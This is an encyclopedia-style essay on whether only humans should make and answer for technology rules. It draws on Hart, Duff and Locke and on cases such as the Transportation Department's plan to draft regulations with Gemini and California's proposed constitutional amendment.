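# Should humans alone make, and answer for, the rules that govern new technologies?

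## What the principle says

Legislatures, regulators, professional bodies and treaty conferences set the rules for new technologies, such as who may fly a drone and how high, which tests a medicine must pass before a doctor may prescribe it, and how large a dose a radiotherapy machine may deliver. Until recently only people could do this work, so nobody had much reason to argue for keeping it that way. Computer programs can now draft a regulation, recommend a decision and, in some settings, carry it out. One common response is that people should continue to govern technology themselves, and should hold back where they do not yet know what a technology is good for.

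That response combines three claims, which together can be called the principle. The authority claim is that only people may decide the rules. The accountability claim is that only people answer for the rules and their consequences. The pause claim is that a technology's use should wait when its benefits are uncertain.

A person can hold any one of these claims and reject the rest. A legislator might insist that elected members write and vote on every rule for delivery robots, but let an injured pedestrian sue the robot itself, with damages paid from a fund attached to it, and want the robots on the pavement tomorrow. That legislator accepts only the authority claim. A harbour board might let software reset the speed limit for ships every hour, with no trial period, and announce that the harbour master will answer for every limit the software sets. The board accepts only the accountability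 claim. A farmer might want a new pesticide kept off the fields until trials show that it raises yields, but not mind whether humans write the rules or answer for them. The farmer accepts only the pause claim.

The accountability claim has two parts, that people answer and that nothing else does. Someone who would let the pedestrian sue both the robot and its manufacturer accepts the first part and denies the second. The pause claim is related to several other principles, the best known of which is the precautionary principle, a family of principles on acting against possible serious harm before the science is settled. But the pause claim applies when the benefit is doubtful, which is a much easier condition to meet.

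### Rules, authority and delegation

A rule is a general standard that binds many people or cases, while a decision settles one case. A speed limit outside schools is a rule, and fining one driver for breaking it is a decision. The authority claim concerns rules, but much of the public argument about machines concerns decisions about loans, prison sentences or targets. The boundary is not entirely firm, because a program that treats ten thousand loan applications alike is applying some standard. If no person wrote that standard, the program has in effect supplied a rule.

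This can happen with a learning system, a program whose behaviour comes from patterns it has extracted from data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. A language model is a learning system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which enables it to answer questions and draft documents, including regulations.

Drafting a rule gives someone influence over it, but not the authority to make it law. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, discusses an example from the philosopher Joel Feinberg. A police chief may recite the marriage ceremony perfectly, but the couple will not be married, because the law gives the power to marry people to a justice of the peace and not to a police chief. Similarly, a lobbyist who writes every clause of a bill has no authority over the law, because that authority comes from the legislature's vote. By this test,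 a language model that drafts a regulation has only influence, as long as someone with the power to adopt the text is the one who adopts it.

Delegation means giving another person, body or machine the power to decide in one's place. Legislators delegate when they pass a statute that lets an agency set exposure limits for a chemical, but not when they only ask the agency for advice. Delegating a decision leaves open who must answer for it. The harbour board delegated the setting of speed limits to software and made the harbour master answerable for them. One of the main disputes over the principle is whether the power to decide and the duty to answer can be separated in this way.

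### What "responsible" can mean

Discussions of responsibility usually start with the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who told a story about a drunken sea captain to show how many senses the word "responsible" has. Karin Boxer analyses the story in a chapter of Pulman's *Hart on Responsibility*. The captain was responsible for the safety of his passengers and crew, which is role responsibility, the duties that come with a place or office. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, which is causal responsibility. There were rumours that he was insane, but the doctors considered him responsible for his actions, which is capacity responsibility. A criminal court then found him responsible for his negligence, a civil court found him responsible for the loss of life and property, and he is morally responsible for the deaths. Hart called these last three uses liability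 responsibility, the first two legal and the third moral.

The captain always said the winter storms were responsible. He may have been wrong about the facts, but he used the word correctly, since storms, animals and objects can all be causally responsible for things. Software can be too, so "The program was responsible for the overdose" may be true, and this is compatible with the accountability claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* makes a similar point about young children, who can cause an outcome without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility.

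Role responsibility is harder to place. Hart doubted that every assigned task counts. A soldier ordered to pick up one piece of rubbish has a duty, but we would hardly call it one of his responsibilities. Hart's best guess was that the word fits duties that need care and attention over a long period. An autopilot has a task for the length of a flight, but it is far from obvious that it owes anyone care. The "nothing else" half of the accountability claim depends on capacity. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, finds two abilities at the core of Hart's account, grasping the considerations that bear on an action and directing one's own behaviour.

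Hart's liability sense covers several things that need separate names. In *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), the philosopher Antony Duff imagines someone who comes home to find their car badly damaged and a driver who admits hitting it. The owner can demand an explanation at once, but whether the owner can also blame the driver depends on the explanation. The driver may have swerved to avoid a small boy, lost steering in a conscientiously maintained car, or just not been paying attention. The driver is answerable in all three cases, because the owner can properly ask for reasons, but is blameworthy only for not paying attention.

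Duff calls the second stage "liability", meaning being open to blame or conviction. Lawyers also use the word for a legal duty to pay for or put right the harm. That meaning is more useful for technology because the duty can exist without blame. A law can require the driver, or an insurer, to pay for the car even though the steering failure was nobody's fault.

Answerability matters for more than assigning blame. Gardner describes a basic kind of responsibility as the ability to explain oneself by giving reasons, either as a justification (it was the right thing to do) or as an excuse (it was not, but there was good reason for the fear or confusion behind it). The reasons may be poor, as long as others can understand them as reasons. People often want this explanation for its own sake.

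Blame takes more than helping to cause harm. Philosophers usually require that the person also had enough control over what happened (the control condition) and knew, or should have known, what might follow (the knowledge condition). Duff illustrates both conditions with a valuable vase. If a child runs down the hall and knocks a visitor into the vase, the visitor lacked control. If the owner has just put the vase behind a door that the visitor then opens, the visitor could not have known that opening the door would break it. The visitor is not to blame in either case, even though the visitor's body helped break the vase.

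Ignorance does not always excuse people from blame. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) gives the example of John, who presses a wall button that he thinks is a light switch. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John threw away the instruction booklet unread, or ignored a warning sign above the button, most philosophers would say that his ignorance was his own fault and that he is still to blame.

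Duff adds that a person can be answerable even without control or knowledge. The visitor who stumbled into the vase still owes the owner an explanation, even if it clears the visitor completely. English law sometimes works similarly. Under the Food Safety Act 1990, a shopkeeper who has sold unsafe food must prove that she took all reasonable precautions to escape conviction. Gardner's view is slightly narrower. He thinks a man who is shoved into someone else has nothing to explain unless he could have done something as he fell to prevent the collision. This disagreement matters more for an official whose only part in an outcome was to switch on a system that someone else built than it does for the visitor.

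### Well-known statements of the principle

The most widely shared version of the principle is a page from an IBM training presentation, supposedly from 1979. It begins "a computer can never be held accountable" and concludes that "a computer must never make a management decision". Willison (2025), in *A computer can never be held accountable*, traces the image to a February 2017 Twitter post that gave the 1979 date. The person who posted it later wrote that a 2019 flood had destroyed the original, which had been found among their father's work papers. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times and could not find the page, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. Bonderud (2025), in *AI decision-making* on IBM's own website, credits the line to an "IBM Training Manual, 1979" but gives no archival reference. The page may well be genuine,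 but its date rests on the word of the person who posted it.

The page's argument goes from accountability to authority, and it depends on an unstated premise that whoever makes a decision must also answer for it. The harbour board would reject that premise, but most people who quote the line seem to accept it without noticing.

Arms control has a more official statement of the principle. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the 1981 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014, and a group of governmental experts agreed on ten possible guiding principles in 2018. States adopted these in November 2019 and added one on the interaction between people and machines. *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin, reproduces the text. Under principle (b), people must retain responsibility for decisions on the use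 of weapons, since "accountability cannot be transferred to machines".

The opening premise is close to IBM's, but the conclusion is weaker. Principle (b) requires human responsibility for decisions but does not require that a person make each one. The negotiations suggest that this was deliberate. States agreed, at least in words, that people are accountable for complying with the laws of war, but they could not agree on how much control people must have at each stage of a weapon's life, which left open who or what decides. The group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its 2019 report at the insistence of the United States.

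Richard Moyes's *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019) describes principle (b) as useful but incomplete. Moyes wrote it for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. He worried that a military might authorise a system to act so widely that a commander would stay accountable under the chain of command without being reasonably responsible for what the system does. In the terms set out above, the commander would be answerable but not blameworthy. On 21 November 2026, the convention's 128 member states agreed to spend two years on the "elaboration" of an international instrument on such weapons, according to *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP report in The New Indian Express. Some of the states had objected to the word "negotiate".

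### The Montréal Declaration

*The Montréal Declaration for a Responsible Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) comes close to stating the whole principle, and its difficulties are instructive. Marc-Antoine Dilhac, Christophe Abrassart, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues wrote it after a year of public consultation with more than 500 citizens, experts and stakeholders.

The Declaration is mild on the pause claim. Its article on prudence asks developers to anticipate harmful consequences and requires strict tests of reliability and security before a system goes on the market, but it does not ask anyone to wait until the benefits are clear. The Declaration also requires a human being to take the final decision in matters that affect a person's life, quality of life or reputation, but only "where time and circumstance permit". The requirement is absolute only for the decision to kill. All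 of this concerns single decisions, and the article on responsibility does not address who may write the rules.

The article is mainly about accountability. Under its first clause, only human beings can be held responsible for decisions that stem from an AI system's recommendations, and for the actions that follow. The fourth makes people responsible if they authorise a system to commit an offence or negligently allow it to. Under the fifth, it is unreasonable to blame the developers or users if the system has proved reliable and people were using it for its intended purpose when it caused harm.

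Suppose a hospital program recommends drug doses and a doctor approves each one. The program has passed every test, and it makes a serious error once in 10,000 prescriptions, less often than doctors working alone. One of those errors kills a patient. By the first clause, the program cannot be responsible. Nobody was negligent, so the fourth clause does not apply, and the fifth protects both the developers and the doctor. The fifth clause does not cover the officials who certified the program, since they neither developed nor used it, but if they did their work carefully, they have as good a defence as anyone, and nobody is left to blame.

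The two clauses are consistent. If only human beings can be responsible, then anyone who is responsible must be human, but there may be cases in which no one is. The first clause therefore does not guarantee that some person will always be responsible for a machine's errors, though readers could easily take it that way because the Declaration says it aims not to lessen human responsibility.

It is also unclear why the fifth clause should free everyone from blame. In a million prescriptions, the program will make about a hundred serious errors. Its developers can calculate this in advance, though they do not know which patients will suffer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on the knowledge condition reports a dispute on this point: some philosophers hold that a person must have foreseen the particular kind of harm that occurred, while others think it enough to have foreseen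 that someone would or might be harmed. On the second view, the developers cannot plead ignorance. If anything frees them from blame, it is that the program does less harm than the doctors did without it, which is a justification. The fifth clause covers only whether the system is reliable, without specifying what it should be compared with.

In older disasters, unlike the case of the dosing program, people were at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) recounts the case of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s and contributed to the deaths of three. Software errors, inadequate testing and exaggerated claims of reliability all contributed. It was hard to blame any single person, but the fifth clause would not have protected anyone who knew how poor the testing was. The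 same article cites Andreas Matthias's 2004 argument that cases where nobody is at fault will become more common as people lose direct control over what computers do.

The fifth clause removes only blame. It does not mention compensation, so a law could still make the hospital or the manufacturer pay. Elsewhere the Declaration requires that a system's decisions about a person's life be justifiable in language that those affected can understand, which implies that somebody owes the patient's family an explanation. Anyone defending the accountability claim has to address whether an explanation and a payment are enough when a person has died because of a decision and nobody did wrong.

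## What counts as a human making a rule

The authority claim is about who decides the rules, so it needs an account of which parts of the work count as deciding. A vote or a signature can turn a draft into law no matter who wrote it. If adoption is all that matters, machines have made hardly any rules so far, and the authority claim forbids very little. But suppose a minister signs forty regulations in one morning, all written by a language model, without knowing what any of them requires. The minister has used a legal power, but it is much less clear that the minister, or anyone else, decided what the rules should be.

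### The steps of rule-making

Someone has to set the aim of a rule, gather evidence, propose options, weigh the trade-offs, write the text and enact it. The steps overlap, and drafters often go back to the evidence when a clause doesn't work. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Administrative Rulemaking, Guidance, and Enforcement Procedures* (2026), in force since 27 May, shows how one large agency divides up these steps.

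| Step | Who does it at the Department of Transportation |
|---|---|
| Setting the aim | The head of a branch, such as the highway safety agency, files a request explaining the need for a rule. A task force of senior officials approves or rejects it. |
| Gathering evidence | The branch assesses costs and benefits, publishes the material it relied on and invites public comment, usually for 30 or 60 days. |
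| Proposing options | For a significant rule, the branch describes the alternatives it considered and explains why it did not choose them. |
| Weighing trade-offs | The branch gives reasons for finding that the benefits outweigh the costs, or explains why a statute or an urgent safety need justifies the rule anyway. |
| Writing the text | A quality officer checks the draft for plain language and technical soundness, and lawyers check that it has legal support. |
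| Enacting | The Secretary of Transportation approves the rule, the White House reviews it if it is significant, and the department publishes it. |

Suppose an agency is considering a weight limit for delivery robots on pavements, and a program that scans hospital records reports a rise in broken ankles along the robots' routes. The program has suggested an aim, but officials still decide whether to adopt it. Similarly, any member of the public can petition the Department of Transportation for a new rule, and the department can refuse. The program would set the aim only if officials had committed themselves to regulating whatever it flagged.

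Governments already use machines to gather evidence. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes a system that Germany's Federal Statistical Office is developing to find the passages in draft laws that affect compliance costs. The office will use AI to estimate costs that the system predicts will be low, and staff will estimate those it predicts will be high by hand. In Britain, a government tool called Parlex searches past debates to forecast how members of parliament might react to a policy. A minister reading such a forecast is in much the same position as one reading an opinion poll.

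But sorting evidence can involve judgement. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the main US public health agency, is using a generative AI tool to analyse public comments. The Department of Transportation has to answer every significant issue that commenters raise, so a program that sorted significant comments from insignificant ones would be judging which objections deserve an answer. Choosing which options to present can involve judgement too. If a model offers weight limits of 30, 50 and 80 kilograms, officials may never think of allowing heavy robots only outside school hours.

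The authority claim matters most in weighing trade-offs. Heavy robots might bring cheap groceries to housebound people, while light ones would do less damage when they hit a pedestrian. Data can show the size of each effect, but not how much the groceries matter compared with the injuries. The Department of Transportation puts a dollar value on preventing a death and uses it to assess safety rules. Once officials have chosen that value, a program can do the multiplication without deciding anything, but if it also chose the value, it would be settling the trade-off.

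Drafters often settle points that nobody raised earlier, even though writing the text looks clerical. For example, they may decide whether "robot" includes a motorised wheelchair that follows its owner, or whether operators must stay under a limit always or only so far as practicable. These choices decide who bears some of the burden, so a machine that drafts a rule may make some of the trade-offs, and officials may not notice.

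The clearest breach would be for a machine to enact a rule, because the rule would bind people without any person having adopted it. The nearest thing to this is SweetREX, a deregulation tool that the Trump administration was developing in August 2025. Public Citizen, an American advocacy group, says the tool could pick out regulations to eliminate, draft the proposal, analyse hundreds of thousands of comments and draft the final rule, with human oversight or approval at the agency's discretion. President Trump had set the general aim by telling agencies to rescind rules that their heads considered unlawful. Officials could leave almost all the remaining work to the software, though one of them would presumably still have to issue the final rule.

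### California's proposed amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, wants to write a version of the authority claim into the state's constitution. According to NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026), she planned to introduce the amendment on 7 December 2026. It would go into Article IV, which covers the legislature's powers, and would invalidate any law in which AI had replaced human decision-making. Two-thirds of each house would have to approve it before it went to the voters.

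Krell does not object to legislators using AI to research, compile, compare and summarise laws, and the amendment would not ban AI from drafting outright. That seems about right, since AI could help with the evidence and the wording while people still made the choices. But Krell did not explain how anyone would establish that AI had replaced a human decision. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told NPR that legislating against the use of AI requires precision about what is prohibited and who is prohibited from using it.

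The penalty makes the vagueness more serious. Suppose a landlord loses a case under a new tenancy law, then learns that the sponsor's aide wrote three of its clauses with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. The landlord has a strong incentive to argue that the whole law is void. A court would then have to work out what the aide chose, what the sponsor understood, and perhaps what the 80 Assembly members and 40 senators thought they were voting for. It may have little evidence, because legislatures, unlike US agencies, generally don't have to give written reasons for their rules.

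Earlier bills show how hard the question would be to answer. Ro Khanna, a California congressman, used ChatGPT to draft portions of federal legislation in 2023, and Alexander Kolodin, an Arizona state representative, used it for part of a 2024 bill on political deepfakes. Clyde Vanel, a New York assemblymember, used an AI model in 2023 to research and draft a proposal on tenants' access to rental agreements. All three disclosed this, but we can know that a chatbot drafted part of a bill without knowing which choices, if any, the politician left to it.

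Better records would help show whether a human made a rule. In *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, Ascher reports that the group Governing for Impact asked the US Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI for a proposed rule, what prompts staff had entered, what the product had returned, and how staff had used and checked the output. With the answers, a court could compare what officials asked for with what they adopted and find the provisions that no person had requested. Ascher accepts that current law may not require agencies to disclose every use. An amendment that made legislators keep such records would meet part of Calo's objection, but the court would still need a standard for judging the records.

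### The Department of Transportation's plan

The US Department of Transportation intends to use AI much more heavily than any of these legislators did. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained records of the plan and interviewed six department staff. In December 2025, more than 100 employees watched a demonstration of the department's version of Gemini, Google's language model. One attendee recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the work of writing regulations.

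Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, told a later meeting that producing a draft rule with Gemini should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. "We want good enough," he said, according to the meeting notes. The department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule that it had not yet published, a staff member told ProPublica. Mike Horton, the department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules.

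The share of the work done by people is a poor measure of who made the rule. Gemini might write nine-tenths of a document, including the legal background and the summary of past accidents, but officials have still made the rule if they choose the safety limit and know why they chose it. They have not made the rule if Gemini writes only the page that contains the limit and the staff just correct its grammar. One employee thought after the demonstration that the staff's job would be to proofread.

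In the demonstration, the presenter took a topic from the audience and typed keywords into Gemini, which produced something resembling a notice of proposed rulemaking, the document in which an agency announces a planned rule. The output was more like a preamble, which explains a rule, and appeared to lack the rule itself, the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations. A staff member recalled the presenter calling most of what goes into preambles "word salad".

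The department's own procedures require the preamble to a final rule to state the rule's basis and purpose, respond to the significant issues that commenters raised, and give a reasoned determination on matters that include costs and benefits. The preamble is supposed to record how officials weighed the trade-offs. A preamble that a model generates from keywords may describe weighing that nobody did. Officials might then have chosen the rule but be unable to give their real reasons for it. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports a related concern that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend.

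The 30-day target would also leave people little time to weigh anything. The procedures give reviewing offices 7 days to comment on a draft and the branch that wrote it 14 days to resolve their comments. If both use all their time, 9 days remain to establish the need, analyse the costs, compare the options and write the draft. The task force that approves new rules meets only about once a month, though officials can waive that stage. Using Gemini to write a draft in 20 minutes does not shorten the other steps unless Gemini does those too.

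The department does not appear to have identified any published rule as Gemini's work since the plan became public. The procedures it issued in April 2026 assign each stage to a named office or official, so formally people still make every decision. But the general requirements for drafting and review are the same whether a person or a program wrote the text, so a draft that a model produced from three keywords would go through the same checks as one whose author settled every trade-off.

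Meanwhile, the department has fewer people to do the checking. It had about 57,000 employees when Trump began his second term and has since shrunk by almost 4,000, including more than 100 attorneys, according to federal data cited by ProPublica. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) discusses the plan alongside a proposal from the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body associated with Elon Musk, to use a language model to rescind half of all federal regulations. The article treats both as attempts to get more work done with fewer resources.

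### Cases outside the United States

In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance that ChatGPT had written. Councillor Ramiro Rosário had asked the chatbot for a measure to stop the city from charging residents to replace stolen water meters. He submitted the result unchanged and revealed its origin only after it became law. Humans still made the decision, so the case does not breach the authority claim. Rosário chose the aim, and his request already contained the main trade-off, that the city should pay instead of the household. His colleagues may have had good reason to resent the secrecy, but they could read what they were voting for.

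The United Arab Emirates has a more ambitious plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office that would use AI to help write and amend laws. Officials said the system would connect legislation with court rulings and public services, track the effects of laws and regularly suggest changes. They expected it to make lawmaking up to 70 per cent faster. Such a system would help set the aims of laws as well as write the text. Its suggestions are like petitions as long as ministers consider each one and feel free to reject it. If ministers come to approve the suggestions routinely, the system will in practice determine which laws change.

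Albania's example is the most famous and probably the least relevant. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented an AI assistant called Diella as a "minister" for public procurement. The authority claim concerns rules, and awarding a contract is a decision about one case, so a program that chose the winners would not breach the claim, though it might be objectionable on other grounds. It would breach the claim if it also set the standard for comparing bids, such as how much a low price should count against a poor safety record. We can't tell from the title of minister whether Diella only chooses winners or also sets the standard.

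South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, got into trouble for something much smaller. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) recounts that he published a post headed "I asked Gemini" on 21 October 2026. The head of the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency had attended a Cabinet meeting the day before. Opposition politicians said this would damage the agency's independence, since it might have to investigate the president. Gemini's answer was that keeping the agency's head out of the Cabinet contradicted the law that places the agency under the president's authority.

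Lee's opponents asked Gemini their own questions and got answers that suited them. One lawmaker, Na Kyung-won, accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Another asked why the country should not just replace the president with Gemini. Lee's office replied that he had only checked facts about the law and had not asked how to govern.

Lee had been calling for such officials to attend since January, so his office is right that Gemini did not make the decision. But he did slightly more than look up a fact. A statute can place an agency under the president without settling whether its head should attend Cabinet meetings every week, which involves a trade-off between supervision and independence. Lee had made that trade-off himself and used Gemini's answer to present it as a matter of law.

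### Bills that lobbyists write

Legislators have never written all their own laws. Legal experts told NPR that staff often draft the text, and that interest groups and lobbyists frequently supply bills that members adopt with few or no changes. The results are still the legislature's laws. If a vote is enough to make a lobbyist's bill a human rule, defenders of the authority claim have to explain why a vote would not do the same for a bill written by an AI model.

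The quality of the draft cannot be the explanation. Cary Coglianese, a professor of law and political science at the University of Pennsylvania, thinks AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudices in lawmaking. A lobbyist, by contrast, may deliberately write a bill that is bad for the public.

One difference between a lobbyist's bill and a model's is that legislators know whom the lobbyist works for. A member who receives a bill from a road haulage association can guess whose interests it favors and look for the loophole. A model's biases are harder to guess, and if hundreds of offices use the same model, the same bias could enter hundreds of laws. This is a serious practical worry, but testing and disclosure could reduce it, and people can still choose a bill that has a hidden bias.

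AI can also produce more drafts than lobbyists, whose bills take time and money to write. Agencies already hire contractors to read and summarise public comments, according to a post on Notice & Comment, the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation, but AI lets them hand over more of the work and get it done faster. Zerzan described the Department of Transportation's approach as "flooding the zone". If the number of drafts rises and the number of readers does not, each draft gets less attention. Calo also worries that legislators who depend on AI may never learn to write laws. Legislators without that skill would probably be worse at spotting what a draft does.

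Whether any person weighed the trade-offs matters most for the authority claim. Suppose the haulage lobbyist drafts a bill exempting trucks under ten years old from a brake inspection. Someone has decided that the savings to hauliers are worth the extra crashes. The decision may be selfish, and the lobbyist had no right to make it for everyone else, but it is a human decision. Suppose instead that a model writes the same exemption because similar ones are common in its training text, and nobody notices. No person has then compared the savings with the crashes. Legislators who pass either bill unread fail their voters, but they breach the authority claim only if they pass the model's.

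This result is awkward for defenders of the authority claim, because it makes a deliberate loophole more acceptable than an accidental one, while many voters would prefer the accident. Defenders can reply that the claim was never meant to cover everything that matters in lawmaking, and that the public can at least confront the lobbyist. They also have to account for the standard clauses that human drafters copy from one statute to the next without much thought. Someone chose those words, but perhaps decades ago and for a different purpose.

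### A definition and its hard cases

These comparisons suggest that people have made a rule if people chose its aim, people settled its main trade-offs or accepted a settlement they understood, and people with the power to adopt it did so while free to refuse. It does not matter who or what wrote the words. A main trade-off is a choice that leaves some people worse off for the sake of others and that informed people could disagree about. Understanding a settlement requires being able to say, before the rule is adopted, what it requires, who it leaves worse off and which alternatives people rejected.

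The Porto Alegre ordinance meets this definition, and so does the lobbyist's brake exemption. The forty regulations the minister signed before lunch do not, unless someone else in the ministry understood them. A regulation that the Department of Transportation drafts with Gemini meets it if the rule writers made the main choices or understood the ones they accepted, but not if they only proofread. A repeal that SweetREX selected and drafted would not meet it if officials approved the repeal without looking into what the old rule achieved. Wanting fewer regulations in general does not settle whether a particular safety rule is worth its cost. How closely officials must examine a draft for their approval to count is a question for the evidence on human oversight.

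It is harder to tell whether humans made a rule when the rule changes automatically. The harbour board that lets software reset the speed limit every hour might have told it to let ships go as fast as possible while keeping the risk of collision below a fixed level. The board has then decided the trade-off between safety and speed, and the software only calculates the limit, much as tax thresholds in some countries rise with prices each year without a new vote. If the board asked only for a "safe and efficient" harbour, the software determines how much safety to give up for speed. Many real instructions would fall somewhere between these two.

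It is also unclear how specific the human choice has to be. Suppose a company trains a drafting model to prefer light regulation whenever a request leaves the matter open, and a legislature adopts one of the model's drafts without noticing the preference. People at the company chose that preference, so they are somewhat like lobbyists who influence every bill, but they have never heard of this rule or the people it affects. If such a general preference is enough, almost anything a model writes could count as human-made, since people made choices throughout its training. If it is not enough, the limits produced by the harbour board's formula may not count as human-made either, because the board never considered most of them.

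Small choices can also add up. A model that drafts a long regulation might settle two hundred minor points about deadlines, forms and definitions, none of them a main trade-off. Together they could move a large share of the cost from big haulage firms to small ones. Officials could understand every clause without knowing that they had chosen to shift that cost.

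## Why rule-making might belong to people alone

Defining human-made rules does not justify insisting on them. A justification must apply even when human rule-making has drawbacks. Suppose a country has a machine that writes safety rules for roads, factories and household goods. Trials show that its rules would save 1,000 more lives a year than the legislature's, at the same cost and without restricting people more. The machine revises its rules every few days as accident reports arrive, and most of the benefit would be lost if legislators studied each revision before adopting it. A bill would therefore let the machine's rules take effect as soon as it issues them.

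The permanent version of the bill gives the machine this power permanently, while the revocable version lets the legislature repeal any of the machine's rules, or switch the machine off, by an ordinary vote. An argument against both versions supports the authority claim as it stands, but an argument against only the permanent version supports the weaker claim that people must be able to revoke the rules, whoever or whatever makes them.

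### Locke on handing over the power to make laws

The English philosopher John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise* (1689) that law gets its authority from consent. People set up a government to protect their lives, liberty and possessions, and only the legislature they have chosen can make law. He concludes in section 141 that the legislature cannot hand this power to anyone else, because the people authorised it "only to make Laws, and not to make Legislators". Similarly, parents who leave a child with a babysitter for the evening have not authorised her to pass the child on to a stranger, however competent.

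The argument runs as follows:

1. Only the people can give anyone the power to make their laws.
2. The people gave that power to the legislature, without the power to appoint other lawmakers.
3. Nobody can pass on a power they do not have.
4. A legislature that lets a machine enact rules passes on the power to make laws.
5. So a legislature may not let a machine enact rules.

The main problem is with premise 4, because legislatures already let other bodies make binding rules. The US Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress, but agencies have become the main source of federal rules on private conduct, as Gordon points out in *Nondelegation*. If a road agency that sets brake standards is using power Congress handed over, Locke's argument rules out much of modern government as well as rule-making by machine. A strict follower of Locke might accept that, but anyone who wants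 to keep agencies needs a way to tell ordinary delegation from a forbidden transfer.

Under the US nondelegation doctrine, Congress may let an agency make rules if the statute contains "an intelligible principle" to guide it, so that the agency carries out a policy Congress chose. The test is easy to pass. Courts have upheld statutes that told an agency only to act in the public interest, and the Supreme Court has used the doctrine to strike down legislation only a couple of times, during the New Deal of the 1930s.

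Coglianese and Lehr (*Regulating by Robot*, 2017) argue that machine-made rules could pass the test too. A learning system needs an objective function, a mathematical statement of what it should maximise or minimise. They reason that if "the public interest" is clear enough for the courts, a precise and measurable goal must be too. They imagine the US workplace safety regulator building a simulation of the employers it regulates. Officials enter a list of possible regulations, the simulated employers learn the most profitable response to each, and the program picks the regulation whose effects best meet the officials' goal. Los Angeles already uses a simpler version to run its traffic lights. Each light sets the rule for drivers at that moment, and no official can really explain why a given light changes when it does.

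A court might still object that a machine is the wrong kind of recipient for lawmaking power. In 1936 the Supreme Court called a grant of such power to private parties "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form", and a machine seems even further removed from Congress than a company is. Coglianese and Lehr reply that companies have interests of their own, whereas a program works toward the goal that officials give it. Officials also keep final control, since they can reject a rule, change the program or shut it off. Coglianese and Lehr compare the program to a measuring instrument, such as a thermometer, which food inspectors use without delegating their authority to it. A federal appeals court ruled in 2004 that the Federal Communications Commission could rely on a private firm's measurements of radio audiences when it limited station ownership.

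A thermometer is a weak analogy for a program that makes rules, because it shows inspectors how warm the fish is but leaves them to decide how much spoiled fish is too much. Coglianese and Lehr's program is still fairly close to an instrument, since officials supply both the goal and the list of candidate rules. Coglianese and Lehr thought that a program could not write rules from scratch. Language models now can, so officials would have to deliberately restrict the program to their list.

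The life-saving machine writes its own candidate rules and, if its goal is vague, decides the trade-offs itself, as the harbour board's software does. Under Coglianese and Lehr's 2017 reading of US law, an instruction only to promote safety might still pass the legal test. That test is therefore a poor guide to Locke's question of who really makes the law.

Agencies, unlike the machine, also have staff who can refuse. *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (The Regulatory Review, 2025) describes government offices as places where officials with different views and incentives fight over decisions, and argues that a liberal state depends on that capacity for internal resistance. If a minister tells a road agency to drop a crash standard as a favour to a carmaker, the engineers may stall, leak the order or resign. The minister would meet no such resistance when changing the machine's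 objective function. Locke had a similar fear, and thought people far worse off under the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others than under that of 100,000 men acting separately.

Locke's argument rules out the permanent version of the bill. He held that a government dissolves when its legislature is altered, and a legislature that gave its power away for good would be altering itself. The revocable version is as defensible as ordinary agencies are. If the legislature has settled the main trade-offs and can take the power back, it has delegated a task without creating a new lawmaker. The legislature would also have to replace the engineers with some check.

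The argument has a gap, though, because it restricts only the legislature. Locke left the form of government to the people, so a referendum could apparently authorise what a parliament may not. Even then, the people could not submit to the machine without limit, because nobody can transfer more power than they have, and Locke held that nobody has arbitrary power over their own life. He also required government by published, standing laws, so that people can know their duty. A speed limit that changes every few days might fail that requirement, however many lives it saved.

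Another of Locke's safeguards is harder to apply to a machine. He preferred assemblies whose members return to being ordinary subjects, because rulers who stay in power develop separate interests and enrich themselves at the people's expense. A machine that sets speed limits will never have to obey them. But if it has no interests, it has no reason to enrich itself, so the danger Locke feared would come from whoever builds or controls it.

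### Living under laws of one's own

In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau wrote that obeying a law one has prescribed to oneself is freedom. Immanuel Kant later described a citizen's freedom as obeying only laws to which the citizen has consented.

Suppose the residents of one block of flats vote for silence after eleven at night, while the landlord of the block next door imposes the same rule. Everyone sleeps equally well, but only the first group is governing itself. This suggests an argument against the machine that does not depend on its making bad rules:

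1. People are free under a law only if they can see themselves as its authors.
2. People cannot see themselves as the authors of a law that a machine enacts.
3. A government should not impose laws under which people are unfree.
4. So a government should not let a machine enact laws.

Premise 1 is demanding, because if authorship means taking part in making a law, almost nobody in a large country is free. A driver who has never heard of the agency that sets tyre standards hardly took part in making them. Risse (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Past, Present, and Future of Democracy*, notes that modern democracies need bureaucracies to run daily affairs, and that citizens may eventually stop seeing themselves as governing.

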